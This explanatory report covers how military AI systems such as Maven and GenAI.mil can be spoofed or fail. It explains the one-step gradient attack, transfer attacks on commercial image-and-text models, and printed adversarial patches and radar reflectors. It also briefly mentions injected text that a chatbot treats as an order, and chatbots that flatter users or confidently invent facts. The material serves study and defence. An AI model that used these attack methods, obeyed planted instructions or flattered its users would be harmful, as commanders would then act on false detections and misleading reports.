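# Spoofing and unpredictable failure in military AI, and what they mean for command

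## What do "spoofing" and "malfunction" mean for military AI?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone video, ranking possible targets or summarising intelligence reports. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a computer derives the software's rules from many examples. The software can mislead a commander if an adversary feeds it something chosen to deceive it, which is called spoofing, or if it fails harmfully with no adversary involved, which is called malfunction.

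Armed forces use this software for command and control, intelligence, logistics, training and drones, among other things, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). The systems that most directly affect what a commander believes and decides are image recognition for drones, software for intelligence and targeting, and chatbots for staffs.

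### Three kinds of system now in use

Drones send back far more video than analysts can watch. In 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven to analyze that video with machine learning. The work continues inside a larger platform, the Maven Smart System, which takes in object detections from drone video, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. A recognition model typically returns a box around each object it finds, a name such as "truck" or "launcher", and a confidence score. The model can run on a server far from the front or on a small computer aboard the drone, where it keeps working when the radio link to the pilot fails.

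Maven is the leading American example of intelligence and targeting software. The government owns it and Palantir develops it. Its feeds include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and officials estimate that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Users can identify a target, weigh the possible responses and follow the outcome in one interface (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

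Use of Maven doubled during the year of the American war on Iran, Operation Epic Fury. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials also said they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. These claims come from people who want the system to grow, and they don't show how many targets the software proposed, how many were already on analysts' lists, or how many proposals were wrong. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has opened Maven to commands across the Marine Corps, and the Pentagon now also uses it for logistics,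 readiness and budgeting.

Staffs use AI mostly through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in 2026. On 23 September 2026, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts the figure slightly higher. Stanley estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used any AI before the portal opened.

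Two million weekly users would be 67 per cent of a workforce of 3 million, the figure in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), or 57 per cent of the 3.5 million cited by the Pentagon's chief technology officer (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). A weekly count is also a better measure of regular use than the Department of War's (2026) total of 1.6 million people for the first six months, which includes anyone who tried the portal once.

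Some of this work is clerical and some is close to operations. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI and builds tools with military units on GenAI.mil, Maven and other platforms. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he describes an AI agent (a model that can carry out steps on a computer as well as write) that cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut the time needed to file a report on an unfolding event from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

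### How a model learns from examples

Rules for recognising a truck are hard to write. A rule that requires wheels, a cab and a long rear section can fail when mud or shadow hides the wheels, or in a picture from above, where a truck looks very different than it does from the side. Machine learning uses labelled examples instead. People collect thousands of pictures and label each one "truck" or "no truck", and the computer learns from these how to get from a picture to the right label.

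A computer stores a small greyscale picture, 100 points wide and 100 high, as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each point. In the simplest kind of model, the computer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are random at first, so the score is meaningless. Suppose a picture labelled "truck" scores 0.3 when it should score 1. The computer calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would bring the score closer to 1, changes each weight a little in the direction that helps, and goes on to the next picture.

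Each step changes a weight *w* to *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* measures the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many passes through the pictures, the weights settle at values that give nearly the right score for most of them. Working systems use neural networks, which learn in the same way but stack many layers of weighted sums, so that later layers respond to combinations of what earlier layers have picked out.

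Language models learn this way too, but ordinary text supplies the labels. The computer predicts the next word in a passage, compares its guess with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights. Further training turns the model into a chatbot. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the scale in his Foreign Policy essay *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) as hundreds of billions of connections and trillions of words of training text.

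These rules are learned, so no engineer wrote one about wheels, and the finished model may contain nothing that corresponds to the idea of a wheel. If most trucks in the training pictures were on roads, weights that respond to roads also reduced the error, so training strengthened them. Engineers test the model on labelled pictures kept out of training. A score of 95 per cent on those pictures is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in snow, in smoke, or against an enemy who has studied it.

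### Spoofing, hacking and jamming

Spoofing a military AI system means deliberately giving its trained model inputs that make it report something false or miss something real. The model might report a decoy as a tank, for example, or miss a real tank. Each kind of system above can be spoofed. Troops paint vehicles to confuse drones. A false report can enter an intelligence platform through one of its ordinary feeds, and a document can contain a sentence that a chatbot treats as an order. Specialists in electronic warfare have long used the same word for counterfeit radio signals, such as imitation satellite-navigation signals that shift a ship's apparent position.

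Hacking means breaking into a computer to change what it does or steal what it holds. Spoofing a recognition model doesn't require a break-in, because an attacker can cause a wrong answer by changing what is in front of the camera. The software is unaltered, so a security scan finds nothing wrong. Scharre compares such weaknesses to those in ordinary computer security, but he places them in how a model is trained and processes information, which he thinks makes them more like optical illusions. An attacker can also combine the two methods, for example by hacking a database to plant false material among a model's training examples and so deceive the model.

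Jamming drowns a signal in noise. The drone's video breaks up or its navigation drops out, so the operator usually knows at once that something is wrong, even if he cannot tell who is causing it. A commander who loses a feed this way can turn to other sources or wait. After a successful spoof, the video is sharp, the link is sound and the screen shows a false detection with high confidence. Nothing prompts the commander to check other sources or wait, and he may act on the detection precisely because everything appears to be working.

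### Malfunction and immaturity

A malfunction is a harmful departure from what a system's users intended, and it can happen without an adversary. Because the definition depends on what users intended, a system can malfunction even when every component performs to specification. For example, if a recognition model labels a bus as a missile launcher and the error leads to a strike on the bus, that is a malfunction, even if test results had led everyone to expect a few wrong labels in every hundred. If an analyst discards the wrong label, the error is not a malfunction because it does no harm.

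Chatbots have their own kinds of malfunction. Scharre names three tendencies of language models: they state made-up information with confidence, reproduce biases in their training data, and agree too readily with the user. Any of these could make an intelligence summary unreliable. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* describes an AI-assisted report that, in spring 2026, wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that poor quality, gaps and bias in the data may lead to unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes.

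An immature system is one that a force fields before testing and experience have established how it behaves under the conditions of use. A model that has found vehicles in a desert for five years may therefore be mature there but immature over a city in winter. Having many users does not make a system mature for every task either, since two million people a week can teach the Pentagon a lot about how chatbots draft memoranda but little about how they handle contradictory intelligence in the first hours of a war. Scharre nevertheless regards the wide release of GenAI.mil as a good way for staff to learn what the models can and cannot do. He is probably right about everyday tasks, because people who use a tool daily run into its limits.

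### Detection, recommendation and action

The damage an error does depends on how much the command relies on the system. At the lowest degree of reliance, the system only detects objects. For example, it labels a shape in a video frame as a launcher, and a person decides whether the label is right, what the launcher means and what to do about it. The person can still look at the frame again to check.

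At the next level, the system recommends an action. It may combine several sources, judge which threat is most urgent and propose a response. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that AI already merges intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, and that this cuts decision time from days to minutes. An officer approving a recommendation has more to check than one looking at a single detection, because a false item may have entered several steps earlier. The speed that makes the system attractive also leaves less time to check.

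At the highest degree, the system acts and people supervise it or review the results. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said that his command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, is deciding task by task whether an agent may act alone or a human should check its work. For now, a human is involved in every task, and the command plans to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

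An organisation chart can understate how much people rely on AI. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes an operator who approves a targeting decision by a neural network whose reasoning he cannot follow, and a supervisor of an autonomous drone fleet who cannot intervene in real time. Both are formally in charge, but neither may be able to stop an error. Reliance can also build up from one unit to another. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so a mistake that one unit enters or accepts can reach the next headquarters as an established fact.

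### Where the two problems meet

Suppose an army trains a model to find enemy fuel trucks, and nearly all the training pictures show the trucks driving in convoy along dirt tracks. The model learns to respond heavily to dust and lines of vehicles. When a drone passes over a row of civilian water tankers on a farm road, the model classifies them as a fuel convoy with high confidence, and the army strikes them. This is a malfunction, because nobody deliberately caused the error. An enemy officer hears of the strike and starts sending his fuel one truck at a time on paved roads, where the model misses it. He also runs empty tankers along farm tracks to draw fire. He is now spoofing the model by exploiting the same weakness that caused the malfunction. The decoy tankers look the same to the analyst at the screen as the farmers' tankers did.

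Such cases support the broader thesis that military AI is both unreliable and exploitable because it is immature. Scharre writes that AI is not yet very reliable, especially in military applications, for which there may be too little training data. Scientists and soldiers also have little experience with it, so they may not know where it will perform well or fail. Each problem makes the other worse, since an unreliable tool is most dangerous to people who cannot tell when to distrust it.

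Scharre treats manipulation by adversaries as a separate danger rather than a result of immaturity, although he adds that robust defences do not yet exist. Persi Paoli and colleagues likewise list poor data and exposure to attack as distinct technical problems. The fuel trucks example links the two, because an opponent may find a system's limits before its users do. Testing and experience should therefore reduce both dangers, since an enemy cannot exploit a weakness that engineers have already found and repaired.

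But the risks of malfunction and spoofing need not fall at the same rate. After years of work, a model might get only one ordinary picture in 10,000 wrong, which would be an excellent record for accidents. An adversary, though, can choose which pictures to show it. If he finds one that the model gets wrong and can present it repeatedly, the model may fail whenever he wants, even though its error rate on ordinary pictures hasn't changed.

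## Why can a trained model be fooled by a small change to its input?

An adversary can make a model fail on demand by taking a picture it gets right and calculating a change that will make it fail. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described how small changes to an input can fool deep neural networks. They started with pictures that a network labelled correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. They found one for every network and picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label a set of altered pictures "ostrich". The average change across 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

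Random changes do far less harm than calculated ones. Szegedy and colleagues found that calculated changes of about 0.06 to images of handwritten digits reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly. The harm therefore comes mainly from the pattern of the change, so an attacker needs a way to find a harmful pattern among the many harmless ones.

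### The one-step attack

The method for fooling a model comes from training, which reduces an error called the loss, *L*. A common choice is *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label. If the model is 88 per cent confident that a truck is a truck, the loss is about 0.13. If it is only 13 per cent confident, the loss is about 2.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss changes as each pixel of the picture gets brighter. Together, these rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇*L*. The attacker can make the model's answer worse by brightening pixels where the rate is positive and darkening pixels where it is negative.

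Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient for an attack that takes one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the altered one, and ε is the most that any point may change. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each rate, so every point becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. The size of each rate doesn't matter because the limit applies to each point separately, so as long as the loss rises roughly in a straight line, the attacker does best by changing every point by the full ε.

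With an ε of 0.007, this one step changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, gave to a photograph. That ε corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record.

### A worked example

The simple truck model described earlier adds up the weighted brightness values to get a raw score, *s*, and converts it into a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Suppose each picture has 100,000 points, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a truck has a raw score of 2. The model is then 88 per cent confident that the picture shows a truck.

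The attacker may change each point by 1/255, one level of brightness out of 256. He darkens the points with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the raw score by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. But because all 100,000 changes lower the score, they add up to 100,000 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 3.9. The raw score falls from 2 to −1.9 and the confidence from 88 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the model no longer reports a truck.

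Random noise of the same strength also moves every point by 1/255, but in a random direction. About half of these changes raise the raw score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change typically grows with the square root of the number of points. Here it is about 0.01 (0.01 × 1/255 × √100,000), so the confidence stays at 88 per cent. The calculated change moves the raw score about 300 times as far as the noise does, although both changes look equally faint to a person.

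The number of points makes a large difference. In a picture of 10,000 points, the same weights and the same change per point would lower the raw score by only 0.39 and reduce confidence to 83 per cent. In general, the shift is ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of points. This assumes that weights stay about the same size as pictures grow. If they shrank in proportion, extra points would not help the attacker.

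A neural network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

### Why the weakness exists

Goodfellow and colleagues considered this near-linearity the primary cause of adversarial examples. If so, very simple models should be vulnerable too. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which the one-step attack raised to 99 per cent. The changes were large, at 0.25 per pixel, but a person could still read the digits. Wrong answers should also fill broad regions instead of isolated spots, because the direction of the change matters more than its exact endpoint. The researchers found this when they moved a picture step by step along the attack direction.

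If the direction of a change is what matters, a change calculated for one picture should often work on others. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single faint patterns that each change a network's label for most natural pictures. The linear explanation was generally accepted by then, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

The way tiny changes add up doesn't explain why training should produce weights that respond to patterns no person would notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns really do help to identify what is in an image. Suppose that pictures of painted metal tend to contain a faint grain. Because the grain helps to identify trucks, training teaches the model to use it, whether or not people can see it. An attacker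 can then erase the grain from a picture of a truck, or add it to a picture of a barn, to mislead the model without visibly changing the picture.

In their definitions, a feature *f*(*x*) is any number calculated from a picture *x*. Let *y* be +1 if the picture shows a truck and −1 if it shows anything else. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A feature that is useful but not robust is fragile.

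To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model would assign it to a wrong class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new models on this set and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new models classified 63.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent.

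In a harder version, each true class always received the same wrong label, so learning from visible shapes would lower the model's accuracy. The model still reached 43.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the faint changes carry real information about the classes, which the linear explanation alone does not predict. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed some that do not exploit fragile features.

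Their description of these features as incomprehensible to humans may also be too strong. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes calculated for several networks revealed frog-like shapes in one case. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for some kinds of adversarial picture more often than expected by chance.

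Recent work looks for a cause in how networks store what they learn. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space, and it usually has more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. An image classifier, for example, may sort pictures into 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so evidence for one concept also counts slightly as evidence for others. An ordinary picture contains few concepts, so these overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can raise the evidence for many unrelated concepts at once. If 200 concepts each rise by 0.05 and each overlaps the attacker's target concept by 0.1, the false evidence for the target adds up to 1.

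In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the crowding in very small networks and found that more crowding generally made them easier to fool. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a small network one dimension for every class, which removed the overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They conclude that crowding is enough to create the weakness, but that the weakness can also arise without it. The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because nobody can yet directly adjust the crowding in them.

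The explanations may be parts of a single one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist attacks stop using fragile features, and so have fewer features to crowd together. It still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, and Gorton and Lewis see no consensus either. But each explanation traces the weakness to something that also makes the model useful, not to a coding mistake that an engineer could find and correct. More experience with a system will therefore not remove the weakness the way it removes ordinary faults.

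### Why an attack on one model works on another

The one-step attack is a white-box attack because it requires the model's weights. An enemy will seldom have the weights of a targeting system, but he can still attempt a black-box attack, which requires no inside knowledge of the model. He can calculate an adversarial example on his own model and use it against the target. This often works, and researchers call it transfer. Alhajjar (2022) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, that transfer lets an outsider approximate a white-box attack.

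Szegedy and colleagues had already measured in 2013 how often pictures altered to fool one network also fool another. They used two small networks, one slightly larger than the other. The smaller network got 20.3 per cent of the pictures altered to fool the larger one wrong, while the larger got only 6.6 per cent wrong in the reverse test. Random noise stronger than the calculated changes caused no errors.

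Each explanation of adversarial examples accounts for transfer differently. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one usually fools another. This would also explain why models tend to make the same mistake. When a simple linear classifier and a deeper network both got an adversarial picture wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time.

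Fragile features would make adversarial examples transfer between models, because the features are in the data and any model can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their mislabelled pictures. The types that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original model.

In the crowding account, the data influence which concepts overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their concepts differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred from one network to another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

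This suggests that keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection if an enemy can train on similar pictures, although an attack calculated on one model doesn't reliably fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 pictures and changes of up to 16/255 per point. The one-step attack fooled the network on which they had calculated it 49.2 per cent of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 11.9 per cent. Repeating the step in small increments raised the success rate on the original network to 99.6 per cent but lowered it on the transformer to 7.5 per cent, probably because the longer calculation exploits peculiarities of the first network that the transformer doesn't share. Attacks designed for transfer do much better,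 and one fooled the transformer 46.3 per cent of the time.

### Models that combine images and text

Many newer models accept a picture and a written question and answer in words. They first convert the picture into numbers with a vision encoder, a network that often comes from an earlier, separately trained model. They may inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this on commercial models whose weights are secret.

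Researchers altered 1,000 pictures so that a model would describe each one as showing the subject of a different picture. They calculated the changes using only openly available models, and changed the brightness of each point by at most 16/255, about 6 per cent of the full range. Then they asked each commercial model to describe the altered pictures. They counted an attack as successful if a separate language model rated the description as matching the false subject.

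| Company | Earlier model | Success rate | Newer model, tested August 2026 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

Two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 55.7 and 59.6 per cent. The newer models are more capable but only slightly harder to fool, except Google's, which is slightly easier. The choice of attack mattered much more. Against six commercial models, including the earlier ones in the table, the new method succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average, the same group's previous method 39.7 per cent, and the weakest older method 0.1 per cent. A model that resists every attack known when a force adopts it may therefore be easy to fool a year later.

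Jia and colleagues were testing their own method, and they measured success by a language model's judgement of similarity, which is a loose measure. They also gave the altered files directly to the models, whereas an enemy usually has to work through a camera. They tested commercial products, and the versions on GenAI.mil may behave differently. Even so, the results undermine the idea that a large, modern model is safe from someone who has never had access to its weights.

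### Why high confidence is no warning

A deceived model can still report high confidence, because confidence is calculated from the raw score alone, and the attack changes that score. In the worked example, the attacker reduced the model's confidence in "truck" to 13 per cent, so its confidence in "no truck" was 87 per cent. If he changes each point by 2/255 instead of 1/255, the raw score falls to −5.8 and the confidence in "no truck" rises to 99.7 per cent.

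Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. One network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of digits altered to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Another mislabelled 87.15 per cent of altered CIFAR-10 pictures with 96.6 per cent confidence. Even a network they had trained on such attacks had an average confidence of 81.4 per cent in its wrong answers. A digit classifier even reported a digit with more than 50 per cent confidence in 98.35 per cent of cases when it was given random static.

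These were small networks, and the figures are more than a decade old. The explanation still applies to any model that calculates its confidence from the score an attacker is changing. A nearly linear model becomes more confident the further an input lies in a given direction, even if nothing in its training data resembled that input. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a design whose confidence falls as an input moves away from familiar examples, and its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. But it coped poorly with normal variation, and they could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and learned the task well.

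Engineers can check that a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence, but the result holds only for pictures like those in the test. A display that hides every detection below 90 per cent would remove many detections whose uncertainty was correctly reported, and could leave a successful spoof on the screen. A chatbot may give no confidence figure to check. The models that Jia and colleagues deceived replied with a short description of something that was not in the picture.

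## Does deception of machine perception work outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacks described so far altered an image file after the picture was taken. An enemy who wants to hide a launcher from a drone can rarely reach the file, so he has to change the launcher itself or the ground around it, and the drone photographs it from a height and angle he does not control. Experiments show that this can work at short range against a detector the attacker knows well, and that it gets harder as the camera moves away. Soldiers in Ukraine use paint, dummies and decoys in large numbers, and some of these are apparently meant to fool AI, but public reports of them include no measurements of their effect on an AI system.

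### From a picture file to a painted object

A change of one brightness level per pixel is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed. Ink cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight shifts the printed colours, and the camera's sensor adds noise. Researchers who attack through the camera therefore usually accept a visible change. They calculate a bold pattern for a limited area, called an adversarial patch, and print it.

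Anyone who looks at such a patch will notice it, but the footage may never reach a person. In the Dutch study *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, some of them from the defence ministry, expected software to sort drone footage first and pass only its detections to an operator, who would never see the image of a plane the software missed.

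The pattern also has to work from many viewpoints, so the attacker cannot calculate it for a single photograph. He looks for the pattern *p* that makes this average as low as possible:

average of *S*(*A*(*p*, *x*, *t*)) over many *x* and *t*

Here *x* is a photograph of the object, *t* is a random change in the pattern's size, rotation and lighting, and *A* is the photograph with the changed pattern pasted in. *S* is the detector's highest score for the object. A pattern that lowers the average is more likely to work in a photograph the attacker has never seen, if the random changes resemble the real ones.

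Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an early success with a 3D-printed turtle. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a video in which the turtle rotates 360 degrees and flips upside down while a vision model keeps labelling it "rifle". The turtle showed that a physical object can fool a model from every side. But it fooled one particular model, and fooling a model with a toy on a table is much easier than doing so with a truck seen from a drone.

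### What an attacker needs to know

The fullest public attempt to judge the military danger is Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues' *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In its scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and radio receivers. AI searches the data because people have time for only a small part of it, and a person then checks what the AI detects.

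The enemy in this scenario can hide the asset so that the AI misses it, or put out decoys that swamp the checkers with false detections. The team studied only hiding, because time and money were limited and the sponsor preferred it. They also excluded attacks that alter data inside American computers, because these require a break-in, and an enemy who had broken in could do more damage in other ways.

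They first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target network. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73 per cent of test pictures correctly. They then ran the one-step attack on it with five levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker without the weights had to train a stand-in network and rely on pictures that fooled it to fool the target too.

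| What the attacker has | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights, and so everything else | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the network was close to useless in every row. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its models' weights and training data, but on these figures complete secrecy raised accuracy by only ten percentage points. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, the network's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

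They suspected that CIFAR-10 made the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because its pictures are so alike that a stand-in model trained on some of them may closely resemble the model under attack. A real enemy would first have to collect and label his own pictures of American targets, taken from roughly the right height. The network was also far simpler than a working military system, and the attack changed every pixel of the image file directly. The test is therefore some evidence about the value of secrecy, but very little about the chance of success on a battlefield.

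Two possible defences both had drawbacks. One was to split the training data in three and train a separate model on each part, leaving two spares if an enemy stole the first. The models were weaker because each had less data, and the no-knowledge attack cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent. The other was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before the network received them. This made the attacks less effective, whatever the attacker knew, but lowered the network's accuracy by 20 per cent.

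### Patches seen from the air

For the camera test, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had computed the patches using full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images.

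When the team pasted the patches into image files, detection fell to nearly zero. In examples filmed from 100 feet (about 30 metres), the patches broke up the detectors' bounding boxes, so that a detector reported the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the patches stopped working.

This is because an object takes up less of the picture as the camera moves away. With the same lens, a patch that spans 80 pixels from 100 feet spans only 20 from 400 feet. Each pixel records the average colour of everything inside it, so the fine parts of the pattern blur together. A longer lens would bring them back, but the attacker doesn't choose the lens. Zhang and colleagues compared the 0.4 kilometres between their drone and the Jeep with a plausible military distance of 250 kilometres, and concluded that hiding something at such distances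 could require patterns as large as football fields, which would only work for objects that rarely move.

The report also includes a calculation for moving vehicles, which assumes, as a note acknowledges, that each frame is an independent trial. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for good software to follow it. But successive frames are almost the same picture, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle might then go undetected for half a minute, until the drone turns.

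The flights were a hard test for the detectors as well as the patches. Two of the three detectors were trained on satellite images of towns, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no patch. The report gives examples of the filmed results but no detection rates.

Reported effects are much stronger in studies that use only digital images. Adhikari and colleagues added patches with a pattern calculated to fool the detector to planes in aerial and satellite images. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and raises few false alarms. A patch one-tenth the width and height of the box around the plane cut the score to 37.8, while random noise of the same size left it at 94.0. Doubling the patch's width and height lowered the scores to 5.6 for the calculated pattern and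 52.3 for the noise. The researchers had not tested a printed patch on a real aircraft, but they expected a similar result.

Those patches were garish. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, tried to make a pattern that people would also overlook, by keeping its colours close to those of the plane underneath. It lowered the detector's score from 99.99 to 6.71, while a plain white patch lowered it to 68.64. But they used only five photographs and calculated a separate patch for each, whereas an air force would need a pattern that works in photographs the enemy has not taken yet.

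Printed patches have worked from somewhat higher than in the RAND flights. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for cars filmed from a tall building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The patches were on paper, and the roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The table of physical results cites another work, so the filming may be older than the 2026 paper.

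Seen from the building, a patch on the car's roof reduced the detector's average score for the car to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. Seen from the drone, the range was 21 to 75 per cent. Strips laid on the ground around the car had been the strongest attack on picture files, but outdoors they left the score at 43 per cent of normal in one case and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee think the roof patch did better because it was consistently visible. This is a reason not to rank attacks by their results on files. The 60-metre results also suggest that RAND's 30-metre limit was specific to its camera, detectors and patches. All these patches came from an attacker with full knowledge of an older detector, and a lower score hides the car only if it falls below the system's threshold for reporting a detection.

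Recent work on clothing and vehicle paint is more favourable to the attacker, but the test conditions were easier. In *AdvTiles* (2026), people walking indoors and outdoors in clothes with a calculated pattern evaded a person detector more than 90 per cent of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *VFACamou* (2026), which aims to defeat detection from drones, reports significantly lower detection rates with clothing that also blends into its surroundings. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. To a camera five metres away, such a model looks roughly like a full-sized car at 120 metres, but without the haze, dust and vibration.

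Plain obstruction also accounts for part of the effect in these experiments. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the detector's average precision was 56.2 on unaltered pictures, 6.0 with the calculated roof patch and 20.0 with a random pattern of the same size. An army that cannot calculate a patch could therefore still get much of the benefit by covering the roof.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar, a type of imaging radar, sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds a picture from the echoes. It works at night and through vegetation. The pictures are hard for an untrained person to read, which makes interpreting them an attractive use for AI.

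Paint does not affect a radar image, so Zhang and colleagues studied corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send a pulse back towards the radar and show up as bright spots. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, and it reached an average precision of 57. When they simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle, the score dropped to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

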